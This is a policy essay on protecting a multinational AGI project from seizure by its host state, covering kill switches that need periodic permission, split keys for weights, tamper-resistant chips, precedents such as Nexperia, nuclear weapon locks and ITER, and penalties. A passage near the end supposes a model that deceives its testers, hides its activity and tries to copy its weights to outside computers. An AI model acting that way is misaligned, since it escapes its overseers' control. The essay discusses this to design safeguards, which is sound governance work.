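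In November the Amsterdam court placed new restrictions on Wingtech's dealings with Nexperia and its managers. By then Wingtech's shares had fallen more than 70% since the start of the year, according to Yicai Global's *China’s Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs* (2026). The officials the court put in charge of Nexperia now plan to ask investors whether they would buy a majority or minority stake. Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026) adds that Wingtech accuses them of proposing to split off the Chinese operations, while they deny planning to divide the company.

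This is close to the last resort that Bostrom describes, with the Netherlands as the host and China as the government that could seize or block what was on its own soil. The Chinese factories gave China bargaining power and probably helped persuade the minister to suspend his order. They did not deter him from issuing it, perhaps because he had not expected such a strong response, and they did not restore the owner's control. Data centres might likewise help the partners in an AI project to hurt the host but not to recover the project.

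The parts of Nexperia's business depended on each other, unlike the data centres in MacAskill's plan. Half of a chip production line makes hardly any finished chips, but an AI project that loses half its data centres can still train and run the same model at half the speed. The partners would therefore have a weaker threat than China had, but a better fallback than Wingtech had. They could strengthen their threat by giving each country a stage of the work that the others could not do. But then any host could stop the whole project, and outsiders who relied on its models would suffer as the carmakers did.

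### More sites and more hosts

Dispersal also makes theft by outsiders more likely, because every site needs guards, vetted staff and protection from hackers. If, for illustration, each site had a 2% chance of having the weights stolen in a given year, a project with eight sites would face a risk of about 15%. The risk would be higher if some countries guarded their sites less well than others.

Dispersal makes it harder for one host to take everything, but it also adds hosts that could take the weights. In MacAskill and Hadshar's illustration, from earlier in the report, the leader of a democracy has a 20% chance of having authoritarian impulses. If all nine founding countries had data centres and those chances were independent, there would be an 87% chance that at least one host had such a leader. Most of these leaders would control only a small part of the compute, but any of them could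 take the model if each site held a full copy of the weights.

If one host country delayed work at its site, for example by refusing a permit, the other sites could keep training with DiLoCo and lose only that site's share of the compute. With ordinary training, one missing site can stall the whole run until the others reorganise.

Spreading the computers over several countries would slow the project somewhat even if every host behaved well. Epoch AI expects companies to prefer single large campuses and to spread out only when they cannot get enough power in one place. Distant sites mean more equipment that can fail, more complicated software and different permits in each country. A future training method might also need far more communication between computers than present ones, which would favour whoever had the largest single site. A joint project committed to sites on several continents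 might then fall behind a more concentrated rival.

The most serious drawback of spreading the computers out may appear in an emergency. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) describes large central sites as attractive for governing AI, because they are easy to detect and belong to few organisations. If the project's safety staff discovered during training that a model was deceiving its testers, the director of a single site could stop the run by cutting the power. With data centres in eight countries, eight directors would have to obey the order, and Douillard and colleagues built their method to keep training even if only one group of chips is still working. A government that thought the danger exaggerated could continue alone with its own copy, and a host that rightly wanted to stop the model could switch off only the part in its own territory.

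## Can partners make a seized project useless to the host?

Under MacAskill's plan, half of the project's computers would be in the United States, and a government that seized them would get working machines. Two published ideas would change that. Bostrom suggests kill switches that would let other countries stop the machines from abroad. MacAskill's note for Forethought also includes kill switches and adds a lock on the model's weights that no country could open alone. In the report's formula, the switches and the lock would both reduce q, the share of the project's value that a host could obtain by force.

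### Switches that need regular permission

In Bostrom's scheme, each of M countries would hold a secret cryptographic key and use it to send signed messages to the data centres at regular intervals. The data centres would run only while messages from at least N countries kept arriving. The host could easily defeat a switch that relied on an "off" signal by cutting the cable first, but under this scheme cutting the cable would stop its own machines.

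Suppose nine countries hold keys (M = 9) and the machines need messages from four of them to keep running (N = 4). If five countries withhold their messages, four still arrive and the machines keep running, but if six do, only three arrive and the machines stop. In general, M − N + 1 countries must withhold their messages to stop the project.

If the host held one of the nine keys, it would keep sending its own message even after seizing the project. Six of the other eight countries would then have to withhold theirs to stop the machines, and the host could prevent this by persuading or bullying three of them to keep sending. The table shows how these numbers change with N.

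| Messages required (N) | Partners who must withhold to stop the machines | Partners the host needs on its side |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 1 |
| 4 | 6 | 3 |
| 6 | 4 | 5 |
| 8 | 2 | 7 |

Requiring more partners to consent before the project can run makes seizure harder, but it also lets a few partners stop the project for bad reasons. MacAskill's plan gives the leaders of all nine founding countries access to the kill switches but doesn't specify how many must act together, which leaves open whether a single country, such as New Zealand, could halt the project.

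### Weights that need six founders to unlock

MacAskill would also encrypt the weights and give each founder a part, "if technically feasible", so that six of the nine would have to agree before anyone could read them. The simplest way to do this is to encrypt the whole file and split only the short key that opens it. In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a method for splitting a key. The project would choose a random polynomial curve of degree five whose value at zero is the key, and give each founder one other point on the curve. Any six points determine the curve and so reveal the key, but five points are compatible with every possible key, so five founders together would learn nothing about the key.

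The host would have one piece and need five more, so any four of the other eight founders could keep the model locked by withholding their pieces. Four founders can also block a major decision under the founders' rule, so the lock would give the partners some physical means of enforcing their votes on deployment.

But a model is useful only while it runs, and chips must be able to read its weights to run it. Once six founders had unlocked the model, every data centre that ran it, including those in the United States, would have a readable copy in memory. Splitting the key therefore protects a backup, or a finished model that the founders have not yet agreed to deploy, but not a model that is serving customers or in training. To protect a model in use or in training, the weights would have to stay encrypted everywhere except inside the chips, and the chips would have to prevent anyone who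 possessed them from extracting the weights.

### How well can hardware resist its owner?

Unlike a thief, a host that has seized a data centre does not have to work quickly or in secret. It has plenty of time and money, some of the world's best engineers, and enough chips to risk ruining many of them. Near AGI, it might also have AI systems to help. Software alone probably would not stop the host for long, so researchers want to build the permission check into the chips.

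*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes the basic idea as a temporary password that unlocks a fixed amount of computation. When the chip has used this up, it shuts down or slows down until its operator gets a new password. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes putting thousands of small circuits in each chip, each of which checks for permission separately. Ten thousand of them would take up about 0.5% of the area of an Nvidia H100.

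This design is for future chips, and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) notes that manufacturers would probably include such features only if a law or treaty required them. Petrie mainly had in mind a secret private project with a budget of about a billion dollars. The relevant case here is a state that openly tries to unlock chips it holds, which he treats as more ambitious.

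Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, propose sealing each chip in an enclosure with a second processor that encrypts all data leaving the enclosure. If anyone tampered with the enclosure, the device would erase its secrets and could also destroy the chip. This would address the problem of readable copies. They are confident that some version is feasible, but expect early versions to be weaker and a very high standard of physical security to take several years. As of 2025, there was no standard for tamper protection suited to AI chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates the feasibility of tamper-proof chips as medium and estimates that they are one to five years away.

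Even a good enclosure might not be enough by itself. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, think some inspections would still be necessary to detect and deter tampering. Inspectors could help while the host kept the agreement, but a host that had seized the project would presumably have sent them home.

The partners would also need to trust whoever made the lock. American companies design most AI chips, so if the United States were the host, the partners would depend on the host's own firms to restrain it. Aarne and Petrie mention long-standing suspicions that the US National Security Agency put subtle weaknesses into two encryption standards. They suggest that rival groups of countries could each build a processor to the same specification, and that the device should lock if the two processors give different results. Inspectors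 could also check devices at random. If they examined one in a thousand, they would have a 63% chance of finding at least one of 1,000 doctored devices.

Belfield proposes that the countries that make the latest chips agree to require features such as shared control, which he calls "akin to distributing a veto". The United States would have to be one of those countries.

### The locks on American nuclear weapons in Europe

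The United States has worried about a host seizing its property. By the early 1960s it had stationed many nuclear weapons in allied countries, some for allied forces to use. After a 1960 military coup in Turkey, staff of a congressional committee told the State Department that the leaders of an army coup "might seize control" of poorly protected weapons there, according to the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents. President Kennedy stopped sending weapons to European allies until there were plans to fit them with locks. One aim, in a phrase the Archive quotes, was to prevent "an Ally Seizing a Weapon".

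Kennedy ordered the locks in June 1962, in the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No 160* (1962). The Atomic Energy Commission estimated that fitting them to all the weapons assigned to NATO would cost about $23 million and take until August 1964. Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, listed four possible aims, from easiest to hardest: stopping a deranged individual, meeting the legal requirements of American control, preventing unauthorised use by American or allied troops, and making a weapon useless to a foreign power that had taken it by force. He wrote that the last was not yet fully possible, because the weapon would have to destroy itself when someone tried to bypass the lock. Kennedy bought the locks anyway, since they would serve the easier aims.

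The locks are still in use on about 100 American bombs in Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Turkey, according to Majnemer (2025). According to Chatham House, American personnel must unlock a bomb before an allied pilot can use it, and the US Air Force keeps custody of the bombs until then. No host is known to have tried to seize one of the bombs, but the American guards and the alliance may have done more to prevent this than the locks.

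The precedent suggests that governments will accept foreign locks on their soil, at least on weapons that belong to a much stronger ally. In a joint AI project, the strongest member would have to accept locks controlled by weaker ones. An AI model would also be harder to secure than a bomb because it would have to be unlocked every day, while a bomb stays locked nearly all the time.

### Chipmaking machines in Taiwan

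A more recent precedent involves ASML, the Dutch company that makes the machines needed for the most advanced chips. In May 2024 Bloomberg reported, citing anonymous sources, that ASML had assured Dutch officials it could remotely shut off its machines in Taiwan if China invaded (*Taiwanese chip giant has invasion defence ready*, Bangkok Post). ASML and its customer TSMC declined to comment, though TSMC's chairman had said the previous September that an invasion would leave its factory "non-operable".

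ASML may not need the switch. According to the same sources, its machines need such frequent upkeep that they quickly stop working without the company's spare parts. An invader would find it much harder to replace the supply of parts and expertise than to bypass a switch. AI chips depend less on their makers. Some fail every year, but a host could probably keep most of a data centre running for years without help.

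### What the partners cannot switch off

In June 2026 the US government told ASML that it suspected one of these machines had reached China, which ASML denied. *ASML's Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography and the Limits of Reverse Engineering in China* (Gilli, Gilli and colleagues, 2026) argues that even a complete machine might speed up work on particular components but would not give its new owner the experience of making thousands of processes work together, the relationships with suppliers or the ability to maintain the machine.

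This should reassure the partners somewhat, because a host that seized an AI project's computers would not automatically get its know-how. But people can take know-how with them, as when former ASML engineers reportedly helped a Chinese laboratory build a prototype by studying older machines. Many of the staff in a joint AI project would be the host's own citizens, and they would remember how they trained the last model even if every chip stopped working. The project's code and training records are also hard to lock, because researchers need to read them every day. With these people and records, the host could train a replacement, although it would have to pay for another full training run.

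A host planning a seizure could also get around the switch by copying the weights while the partners were still sending their messages, then running the copies on other chips. In the earlier example, the United States took 10 units of compute from the project and about 20 from other American owners. If the partners disabled the project's 10, the United States would still have about twice as much compute as the partners. The switch would therefore be of limited use unless the weights were also locked or most other American chips had switches too. The host could also obtain new chips without switches over time, though Aarne and Petrie expect this to be gradual enough for other countries to react.

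### Blackmail, accidents and attacks

If hospitals and banks came to rely on the project's models, a few partners could threaten to stop the machines unless they got a larger share of the profits. Aarne and Petrie worry that some members could hold such a system hostage. They add that some people might welcome this power if it gave weaker members a fairer share of the benefits or forced the others to be more careful about safety.

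One remedy is to let a smaller group of countries extend existing permissions while the members argue. Another is to let chips always run certain approved models, so that a hospital's software, for example, would keep working during a dispute. But the host could also keep using those models, and Aarne and Petrie think this exception would be very hard to build into early versions.

A false alarm could also halt vital services. Partners might withhold their messages after seeing soldiers enter a data centre, then learn that the soldiers were responding to a bomb threat. Longer permissions would allow time to sort out such mistakes, and Petrie suggests making each one last for days so that engineers could repair a broken connection. But longer permissions would also give a host more time. In the earlier example, a host with half the chips needed 20 days to finish a nearly complete training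 run. It could finish before the machines stopped if each permission lasted 30 days, but not if each lasted three. With three-day permissions, however, a cyberattack that silenced the partners for a week would stop the project for everyone.

Petrie warns that someone who destroyed all the keys could disable the chips permanently, and that someone who stole them could run the chips without permission. A hostile state that could not build a rival project might be content to shut this one down. Backup keys would guard against destruction, but they would also create more copies that could be stolen.

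### Would a host accept the switch?

The United States might refuse to let foreign governments shut down computers that its economy, and perhaps its armed forces, depended on. The Pentagon objected to far less in its dispute with Anthropic. Petrie and colleagues suggest that export rules could require chips to erase or disable themselves if an untrusted country seized them. The US government might support this for American chips abroad but oppose it for chips in the United States.

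The United States might accept a switch that worked in both directions, so that it could also stop the partners' half of the computers. Aarne and Petrie discuss a mutual veto of this kind, but warn that, at worst, a country that had secretly found a way around the locks on its own chips could refuse permission for everyone else's, leaving itself the only one with working computers. In that case, the switch would have made seizure more attractive by raising the value of denying the technology to others.

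Timing is another obstacle. The host is most likely to accept a switch at the beginning, when it still needs the partners' money and chips, but hardware that could resist a state may not be ready by then. The partners could ask the host to promise to install it later, but the switch was meant to save them from relying on such promises.

### When would a delay be enough?

A lock that the host eventually breaks can still make seizure unattractive if the model loses value in the meantime. Suppose a seized model loses half its value every seven months it stands idle, about the time the world's AI computing capacity takes to double. In the report's basic example, a host that could obtain 90% of the project's value would gain from seizing it once that value passed 79. A lock that held for one month would raise this threshold to about 102, and a three-month lock would raise it to about 202. If the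 lock held for more than about five and a half months, seizure would never leave the host better off.

Locking the seized model works only if other developers keep improving theirs in the meantime. Partners with their own computers and a readable copy of the weights could do that, and even a month's delay might let them finish a training run before the host does. If the partners had stopped training large models, as MacAskill's plan requires, and could not use the project's model without the host, the seized model would lose little value while it was locked.

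A few weeks might also be enough if the host had acted in a panic or without legal authority. Truman's seizure of the steel mills and the Dutch minister's order against Nexperia each lasted only seven or eight weeks. A host that held locked machines for that long would gain little from them before it had to give them back.

A delay would help least against a host that believed it had seized a finished AGI and that nobody else was close to building one. Such a host might be willing to spend a year breaking the lock.

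## Which host, owners and penalties would lower the risk?

The choice of host affects how well the other safeguards work. For example, a foreign kill switch or the loss of foreign chips would worry Singapore much more than it would worry the United States. A powerful host can defy its partners, but a weak one may be unable to protect the project from other governments even if it keeps its promises. The partners could also agree on penalties in advance, or sell shares to influential people in the host country, who would then lose from a seizure.

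### Comparing the possible sites

The table assumes a project that needs five gigawatts of electricity, as Belfield expects for the largest training run of 2030.

| Site | Temptation to seize | Exposure to partners' retaliation | Ability to defend the site | Power and chips | Courts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading AI power (United States) | High near AGI | Moderate | Strong | Best available | Independent, but cautious in a war |
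| Small neutral state (Singapore) | Lower, because it could not expand what it took | Very high | Weak against a large power | Too little power; imported chips | Respected in commercial disputes |
| Several hosts | Lower for each | High, since each has assets in the others | Varies by site | Good in total | Vary by site |
| Internationalised territory | High for the neighbours | Depends on the neighbour | Very weak | Probably from a neighbour | The founders would have to create them |
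| Ship or sea platform | Low for a small flag state, higher for a naval power | Depends on who takes it | Weak without a navy | Very poor | Those of the flag state |
| Orbit | High for whoever controls the ground stations | Depends on the launching country | Nobody can raid it, but missiles can reach it | Unproven at this scale | Those of the registering state |

The partners would have some leverage over the United States. Forethought points out that the United States could have built Intelsat's satellite network alone, and thinks it depends more on its allies for AGI than it did for Intelsat. But the United States has more compute outside the project than any other potential host, so it could most easily do without the partners after a seizure.

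Singapore is at the other extreme. Its foreign trade is about three times the size of its economy, and it burns imported gas to make nearly all its electricity. If it seized the project, the partners could seriously harm the country within weeks. But any other large trading power could also do that harm, for reasons of its own. Singapore also lacks the electricity for the project, which would need more than half as much power as the whole country now uses at its peak of about 8 gigawatts.

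A medium-sized ally of the partners, such as Canada, might be a reasonable compromise. It has more power, a defence alliance and no leading AI programme that could absorb what it seized. About three-quarters of Canada's exports go to the United States, so American retaliation would be very effective if the United States were a partner. But the United States might not join a project that it didn't host. It would then have the same economic power over Canada but no reason to use it for the project's benefit.

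### Pressure from outside: the court in The Hague

The International Criminal Court (ICC) has 125 member states, and its host, the Netherlands, supports it. The United States is not a member. It objects to the court claiming jurisdiction over citizens of non-member states, including American soldiers, and has condemned the court's arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister.

On 9 October 2026 the United States announced sanctions on the whole International Criminal Court, after earlier sanctions on 13 of its judges and officials. The new sanctions will freeze any assets the court has in the United States and bar Americans from providing it with money, goods or services. The government delayed them for 180 days, until 7 April 2027, to allow talks (Gore-Langton, 2026, *ABN Amro caught in crossfire amid ICC sanctions*).

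The International Criminal Court is vulnerable because it relies on American suppliers. A court official said that more than 90% of its work depended directly or indirectly on American companies at the start of 2025, according to the Asser Institute's *US sanctions against the ICC* (2026). When the United States sanctioned the chief prosecutor that year, he lost access to his Microsoft email, according to ABC News' *The Netherlands is bracing for potentially devastating US sanctions against the ICC* (2026). TechRadar's *The International Criminal Court is ditching Microsoft software* reports that Microsoft denied ever stopping or suspending its services to the court. The court has since moved to a German software provider and to insurers and financial firms with no American presence.

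The court's bank, ABN Amro, is harder to replace. The Dutch state is its largest shareholder, but the United States could fine the bank or even sanction it for serving the court. One of the bank's divisions, which made a net profit of €298 million in 2025, has a large American business.

The sanctions have also frightened organisations they do not cover. *Human rights orgs cut ties with ICC under US sanctions pressure* (Comiteau, 2026) reports that journalists surveyed 100 non-profit groups, some of which supply the court with evidence, and found that at least 20 had ended or considerably reduced their cooperation. The Dutch foreign ministry said that hosting the court gave it no special responsibility to protect these groups.

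The European Union's blocking statute could forbid European companies to obey the sanctions. *'Piece by piece'* (Quell, 2026) reports that the Dutch foreign minister called it the "nuclear option". James Patrick Sexton, a sanctions researcher at the Asser Institute, doubts that it would work, because most companies would rather pay a European fine than lose access to the American financial system. The US Treasury has issued some exemptions, including one for certain telecommunications and business software (Mr. Sanctions, *October 9, 2026*, 2026), but it can withdraw them at any time.

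US pressure on the International Criminal Court may be working before the main sanctions begin. The court's members moved their annual meeting from UN headquarters to The Hague, partly because the court's president is under sanctions and some delegates face visa restrictions (Jimenez Martinez, 2026, *Governing Under Siege*). Several diplomats said privately that the members could clarify the court's power to prosecute sitting leaders of non-member states, one of the main points in dispute (van den Berg, 2026, *International Criminal Court meets under cloud of US sanctions*). On 7 December the members unanimously approved terms for contacts with Washington (van den Berg, 2026, *ICC states adopt resolution for trying to mitigate or delay US sanctions*).

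An AI project in the Netherlands or Singapore would be at least as exposed to American sanctions, because American companies design most AI chips. The United States could stop deliveries and frighten off the project's bank even if the host had done nothing wrong. But sanctions would not give the United States the model's weights. Moving the project out of the United States would therefore make seizure less likely but a loss of supplies more likely. That trade-off might be good late in the project, when the computers were already in place and could run for years, but it would be poor at the start, when the project still had to buy everything.

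### Attacks on data centres in the Gulf

Unlike Singapore, the United Arab Emirates has plenty of energy and money. In May 2025 it announced a data-centre complex that would use five gigawatts, but it had to spend years persuading the United States to sell it the best chips.

In early March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel began bombing Iran, Iranian drones struck American-owned data centres in the Gulf. Six months later, Amazon sites in the Emirates and Bahrain were still mostly offline, according to *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (Hindustan Times, 2026). Some customers lost data permanently (Markovic, *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain*, 2026). In July, Iran said it had also hit Amazon's main site in Bahrain with cruise missiles (TechSpot, *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain*,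 2026). By September, OpenAI, the planned first tenant of the Emirati complex, had still not signed a lease.

These were ordinary cloud data centres, and Iran attacked them because of who owned them. If outsiders feared a joint project, it might have more enemies than Amazon does. The Emirates host American forces and have American air defences, but these did not stop every drone. A site in Virginia would be much safer from Iran because it is far away.

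### Could the project do without a host?

Governments have tried putting disputed places under international control. After the First World War, the victors took Danzig from Germany and made it a Free City under the protection of the League of Nations, which sent a High Commissioner but no army. Nearly all the residents were German, and the Nazis won the city's election in 1933. On 1 September 1939, Germany invaded Poland and annexed Danzig, and the city's own police helped attack the Polish post office there.

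In Tangier, on the Moroccan coast, one of the partners took over the city. France, Spain and Britain agreed in 1923 to run it as a neutral zone without military forces. Spain occupied it on 14 June 1940, the day German troops entered Paris, saying that it was protecting the city's neutrality, and stayed until 1945.

An advantage of an international territory is that it has no national parliament that could pass a requisition law. But the founders would have to supply it with police, electricity and protection from its neighbours for as long as the project lasted, and in both cities the founders were least able to help when the territory most needed it.

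Sites at sea or in orbit are also subject to national law. A ship on the high seas is under the jurisdiction of the state whose flag it flies, and the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 gives jurisdiction over a satellite to the state that registers it. A small flag state would struggle to send soldiers to a distant ship, but a country with a large navy could do so.

Electricity is the bigger obstacle. Russia's floating nuclear power station, the *Akademik Lomonosov*, produces 70 megawatts, so a five-gigawatt project would need about 70 of them. In orbit, the project would need roughly 12 square kilometres of solar panels, if they turned 30% of sunlight into electricity. It would still control its satellites from the ground, where a host could seize the control centre.

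### Would private shareholders protect the project?

Companies that build expensive infrastructure in countries with weak courts sometimes bring in prominent local families as co-investors. Bostrom hopes that wide shareholding would protect AGI Corp in the same way, because politicians and business leaders who owned shares would lose money if their government seized it. He thinks this could make private ownership more reassuring to foreigners than ownership by governments alone.

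According to Bostrom, the richest 1% of Americans own 54% of the shares that Americans hold in public companies. If Americans owned $4 trillion of AGI Corp in the same proportions, the richest 1% would have more than $2 trillion at stake, and many of them have the connections to lobby senators.

But investors would lose that money only if the government took the company without paying. American law requires compensation, and investors who mainly wanted a profit might accept a good price. They would also have little reason to object if the government copied the weights and left their shares alone. The foreign partners, who wanted influence over the AI, would lose that influence in either case.

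Domestic shareholders could even gain if the government forced foreigners to sell. In 2024 Congress required the Chinese company ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business or see the app banned. One of ByteDance's main American investors was a trading firm whose co-founder, Jeff Yass, is a large Republican donor. President Trump, who had tried to ban TikTok in 2020, opposed the law in 2024 and repeatedly delayed enforcing it in 2025. Nobody has shown that Yass's stake changed Trump's mind, but the reversal is roughly what Bostrom's theory predicts. In January 2026 a group of mostly American investors, including some of ByteDance's existing backers, took over the business, and ByteDance kept just under 20%. The American shareholders may have helped to save the app, but ByteDance still lost control of the American business.

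Private ownership could also add to public anger at windfall profits. Bostrom warns that people who felt left out might resent an entirely private company. Concentrated ownership makes this worse, though it also gives the shareholders their influence. Bostrom suggests letting states and pension funds own part of the company, and having it provide some tools free or at cost. This might help, but shared ownership gives each person very little. If a public fund held $1 trillion of the shares for all Americans, each would have about $3,000, and a politician could offer them more by promising to take the whole company.

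Bostrom presents his model as one that any technologically capable country could host. One objection is that property rights are weaker in China, where the courts are less independent and the Communist Party has more say in how companies are run. A defender can reply that a Chinese company would fit the model only if foreign investors had reliable assurances, so weaker property rights make a Chinese version less likely but not less desirable. This follows from how the model is defined, but partners choosing a host still need to know whether the assurances would hold.

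Influential shareholders did not protect Ant Group, a Chinese payments company, from government intervention. Its shareholders included the national pension fund and, according to press reports, investment firms with links to powerful political families. In November 2020, regulators stopped Ant's sale of more than $30 billion in shares two days before it was due. The reports said one reason was the leadership's unease about who stood to profit. Well-connected shareholders may attract a government's suspicion if they belong to a rival faction.

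### How fast would the penalties work?

A host that expects AGI within months will care little about a court award against it in ten years. The partners therefore need penalties that hurt quickly, and they must be willing to use them.

| Penalty | When it would start to hurt | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Freezing the host's money abroad | Days | The host may keep little there |
| Forfeiting a deposit | Days or weeks | Must be very large |
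| Automatic sanctions | About a month | Other countries may ignore them |
| Stopping chips and chipmaking equipment | Months | Costs the partners' own companies a customer |
| Investment arbitration | Usually years | The host may refuse to pay |

Governments can freeze another country's money quickly but have found it much harder to use. Within four days of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, Western governments had moved to freeze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves. In December 2025, European Union leaders failed to agree on lending the money to Ukraine, largely because Belgium, where most of it was held, feared lawsuits and Russian retaliation. The United States keeps relatively little public money abroad, so the partners would have little to freeze unless it had paid a deposit in advance.

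That deposit would have to be enormous. A host that could obtain 90% of the project's value, as in the earlier example, would gain an extra $114 billion by seizing a project worth $300 billion. If the other penalties came to $30 billion, the deposit would have to exceed $84 billion. If the project then doubled in value, the deposit would have to exceed $198 billion. No government is likely to deposit that much cash, but the host might agree to leave its share of the profits in an account abroad for several years, so that the deposit grew with the project. A neutral bank would have to hold the money, and arbitrators would need a firm deadline for deciding whether the host had broken the agreement.

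The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran shows how to make sanctions nearly automatic. Baruch had wanted to abolish the veto over punishments. The Iran agreement kept the veto but prevented its use to block sanctions. Once a member complained, the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council passed a resolution to keep them lifted, which any permanent member could veto. Britain, France and Germany complained on 28 August 2025, and the sanctions returned a month later, but Russia and China refused to recognise them.

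Partners could apply the same idea to chips by making export licences expire every month unless a majority confirmed that the host was keeping the agreement. No government would then have to take the first step against a powerful ally. Belfield proposes a similar "Secure Chips Agreement" for safety rules, under which countries without approved regulation could not import advanced chips. He notes that each of the goods covered by nuclear export controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Many steps in making AI chips have fewer, so fewer governments would have to cooperate.

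An embargo would still take effect slowly. A host that received no new chips would lose only about 9% of its share of the world's AI computing capacity in the first four weeks, at the present rate of global growth. Cutting off spare parts and maintenance for its chip factories might hurt sooner.

Investment arbitration is even slower. Russia arrested the main owner of the oil company Yukos in 2003, sent the company huge tax bills and auctioned its largest oil producer in 2004. In 2014 arbitrators awarded the former majority shareholders about $50 billion. The Dutch Supreme Court rejected Russia's final challenge in October 2025, but Russia has not paid. Arbitrators can sometimes issue emergency orders much faster. In January 2015 one in Stockholm took about a week to order Ukraine to stop charging the British gas company JKX a higher royalty, but Ukrainian courts then disagreed about whether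 to enforce the order. Arbitration can repay private investors, as the award to the Norwegian shipowners did, and the prospect of it may deter a host that still wants foreign capital.

### Would the partners carry out their threats?

The dispute over the ICC offers some recent evidence. Canada, Denmark, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands and Britain, all members of the court, answered the October sanctions with a joint statement of strong disagreement, but did not threaten the United States with any penalty. Five of them are founders in MacAskill's plan. The eight may have been wise to leave room for talks, and the court matters less to them than AGI would. But they would have to do much more to punish the United States for seizing an AI project.

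Partners would probably be more willing to punish a smaller host. All of them could afford to stop trading with Singapore for a few months, but few could afford to do the same with the United States. If the United States is the host, the most believable penalties are therefore those that take effect unless the partners stop them, and those that cost the partners little, such as keeping money they already hold.

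## When should a host be allowed to step in?

The safeguards discussed so far would keep the host away from the project even if the project became dangerous. A model might escape its operators' control. The managers might be reckless, perhaps because they feared a rival was ahead, or a few of them might secretly be training the model to obey them alone. In any of these cases, the host could probably help fastest, because its police are nearby and its power company can cut off the electricity. The partners might be on another continent and need to meet before acting.

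If a laboratory is inviolable, the police can enter only with its director's consent. An honest director would give it in an obvious emergency, but the director might not believe the warning or might be part of the problem. The immunity that protects the project from a raid would then also keep out people who could stop the emergency.

### Three kinds of danger

Suppose a model in training begins to act against its operators, and within days it is hiding its activity and trying to copy its weights to outside computers. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) argues that losing control is the default outcome if developers soon build AI far more capable than people. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) warns that a powerful enough model could escape before its training is complete.

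Strong immunity would be harmful in an emergency if it delayed the response by even a day. Spreading the computers over several countries would also be harmful, because the host could cut the power only on its own soil. Remote disabling would help most, since it reaches every site, but the version that resists a hostile host is slow. If each permission lasts three days, the machines could run for up to three days after the partners stop renewing it. The project would therefore also need a fast "off" signal, which would work only if nobody had cut the cable. Neither method would reach a copy of the model already on someone else's computers.

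Humans could also lose influence slowly. Over ten years, say, ministries, banks and courts might hand more and more decisions to the project's models because the models were cheaper and usually better. Eventually, few officials would be able to check those decisions or take them back. No one would have a reason to call the police on any particular day, and the host might be earning a lot of tax from the arrangement.

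Immunity would do some harm in this case because it would keep out the host's courts and regulators, who might otherwise demand explanations. The location of the computers would hardly matter. A remote off switch would be useful in the early years, but later, using it would also stop hospitals and payments, so nobody would want to. It would help more to require a decision before each step that is hard to reverse, such as letting a model run a country's payment system.

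In the third scenario, the host's government uses the project to entrench itself. A president might use the models to watch his opponents and to replace officials who would refuse illegal orders. The safeguards were designed for a host like this. Immunity would give the staff a legal reason to refuse his orders, and computers abroad would leave the partners with a working model. But under MacAskill's plan the United States would already run the project from day to day, so its president might be able to do much of this without breaking any rule. If the plotters were instead a faction inside the project, immunity would protect them from an elected government trying to stop them.

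| Danger | Strong immunity | Computers in several countries | Remote disabling |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI acts against its operators within days | Harms, if the director refuses help | Harms, because every site has to stop | Helps, if there is a fast signal |
| Slow loss of human influence | Harms somewhat | Little effect | Helps only before people depend on the models |
| Host government entrenches itself | Helps for a while | Helps | Helps, unless the host has copied the weights |

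Of the three measures, only remote disabling would help against both a runaway model and a hostile host. Immunity most needs an exception, and the immunity of some existing laboratories already includes one.

### What ITER's partners let France do

ITER is an experimental fusion reactor that China, the European Union, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States are building together in southern France. It has broad immunity, but its founding treaty, the *Agreement on the Establishment of the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization* (Official Journal, 2006), requires it to obey French law on nuclear safety, radiation, health and the environment. The immunity does not weaken that duty. Decisions on these matters also need the agreement of Euratom, the European nuclear body that is formally the host, so the other members cannot outvote Europe on them.

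ITER's headquarters agreement with France, in the Journal officiel de la République française's *Décret no 2008-334 du 11 avril 2008* (2008), makes ITER's buildings inviolable but allows France to carry out nuclear safety inspections. France may initially make between five and ten a year, some unannounced, and the agreement treats the director-general as having consented to them. If France thinks ITER is breaking the safety rules, it first tells ITER what to correct and by when. If they find no solution in time, France may impose protective measures, and in an urgent case it may order ITER to suspend operations. It may do this at once if the danger is serious and imminent.

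France can stop ITER's machine but may not requisition, confiscate or expropriate the project's property. Partners in an AI project should want their host to have the same power and the same limit. But a suspension has no expiry date, and the other members don't have to confirm it.

France's nuclear regulator, ASN, used its ordinary licensing powers to hold up ITER in 2022. It had made several construction steps "hold points", which ITER may not pass without its approval. One came before ITER could weld together the first two sections of the reactor's vacuum vessel. *Tokamak assembly hold point* (Perrier, 2022), ITER's own account, describes this welding as irreversible. ASN refused its approval on 25 January (ASN, 2022).

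ITER had not shown that its staff would be safe from radiation, and its shielding design was unfinished. More shielding would put more weight on the reactor's concrete slab, which had already come away from some of its earthquake supports. The first two sections of the vessel also had the wrong dimensions, so the planned welding method might not work. ASN urged ITER to avoid hard-to-reverse work on those sections.

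ASN reported that ITER lowered the first section into place that May anyway, without welding it, and had to lift it out again for repairs in 2023. The regulator's caution was probably justified. But the hold was still in force at the end of 2024, and ASN expected ITER to apply again in 2026. A fusion experiment can survive a delay of several years, but a delay that long would amount to closure for an AI project.

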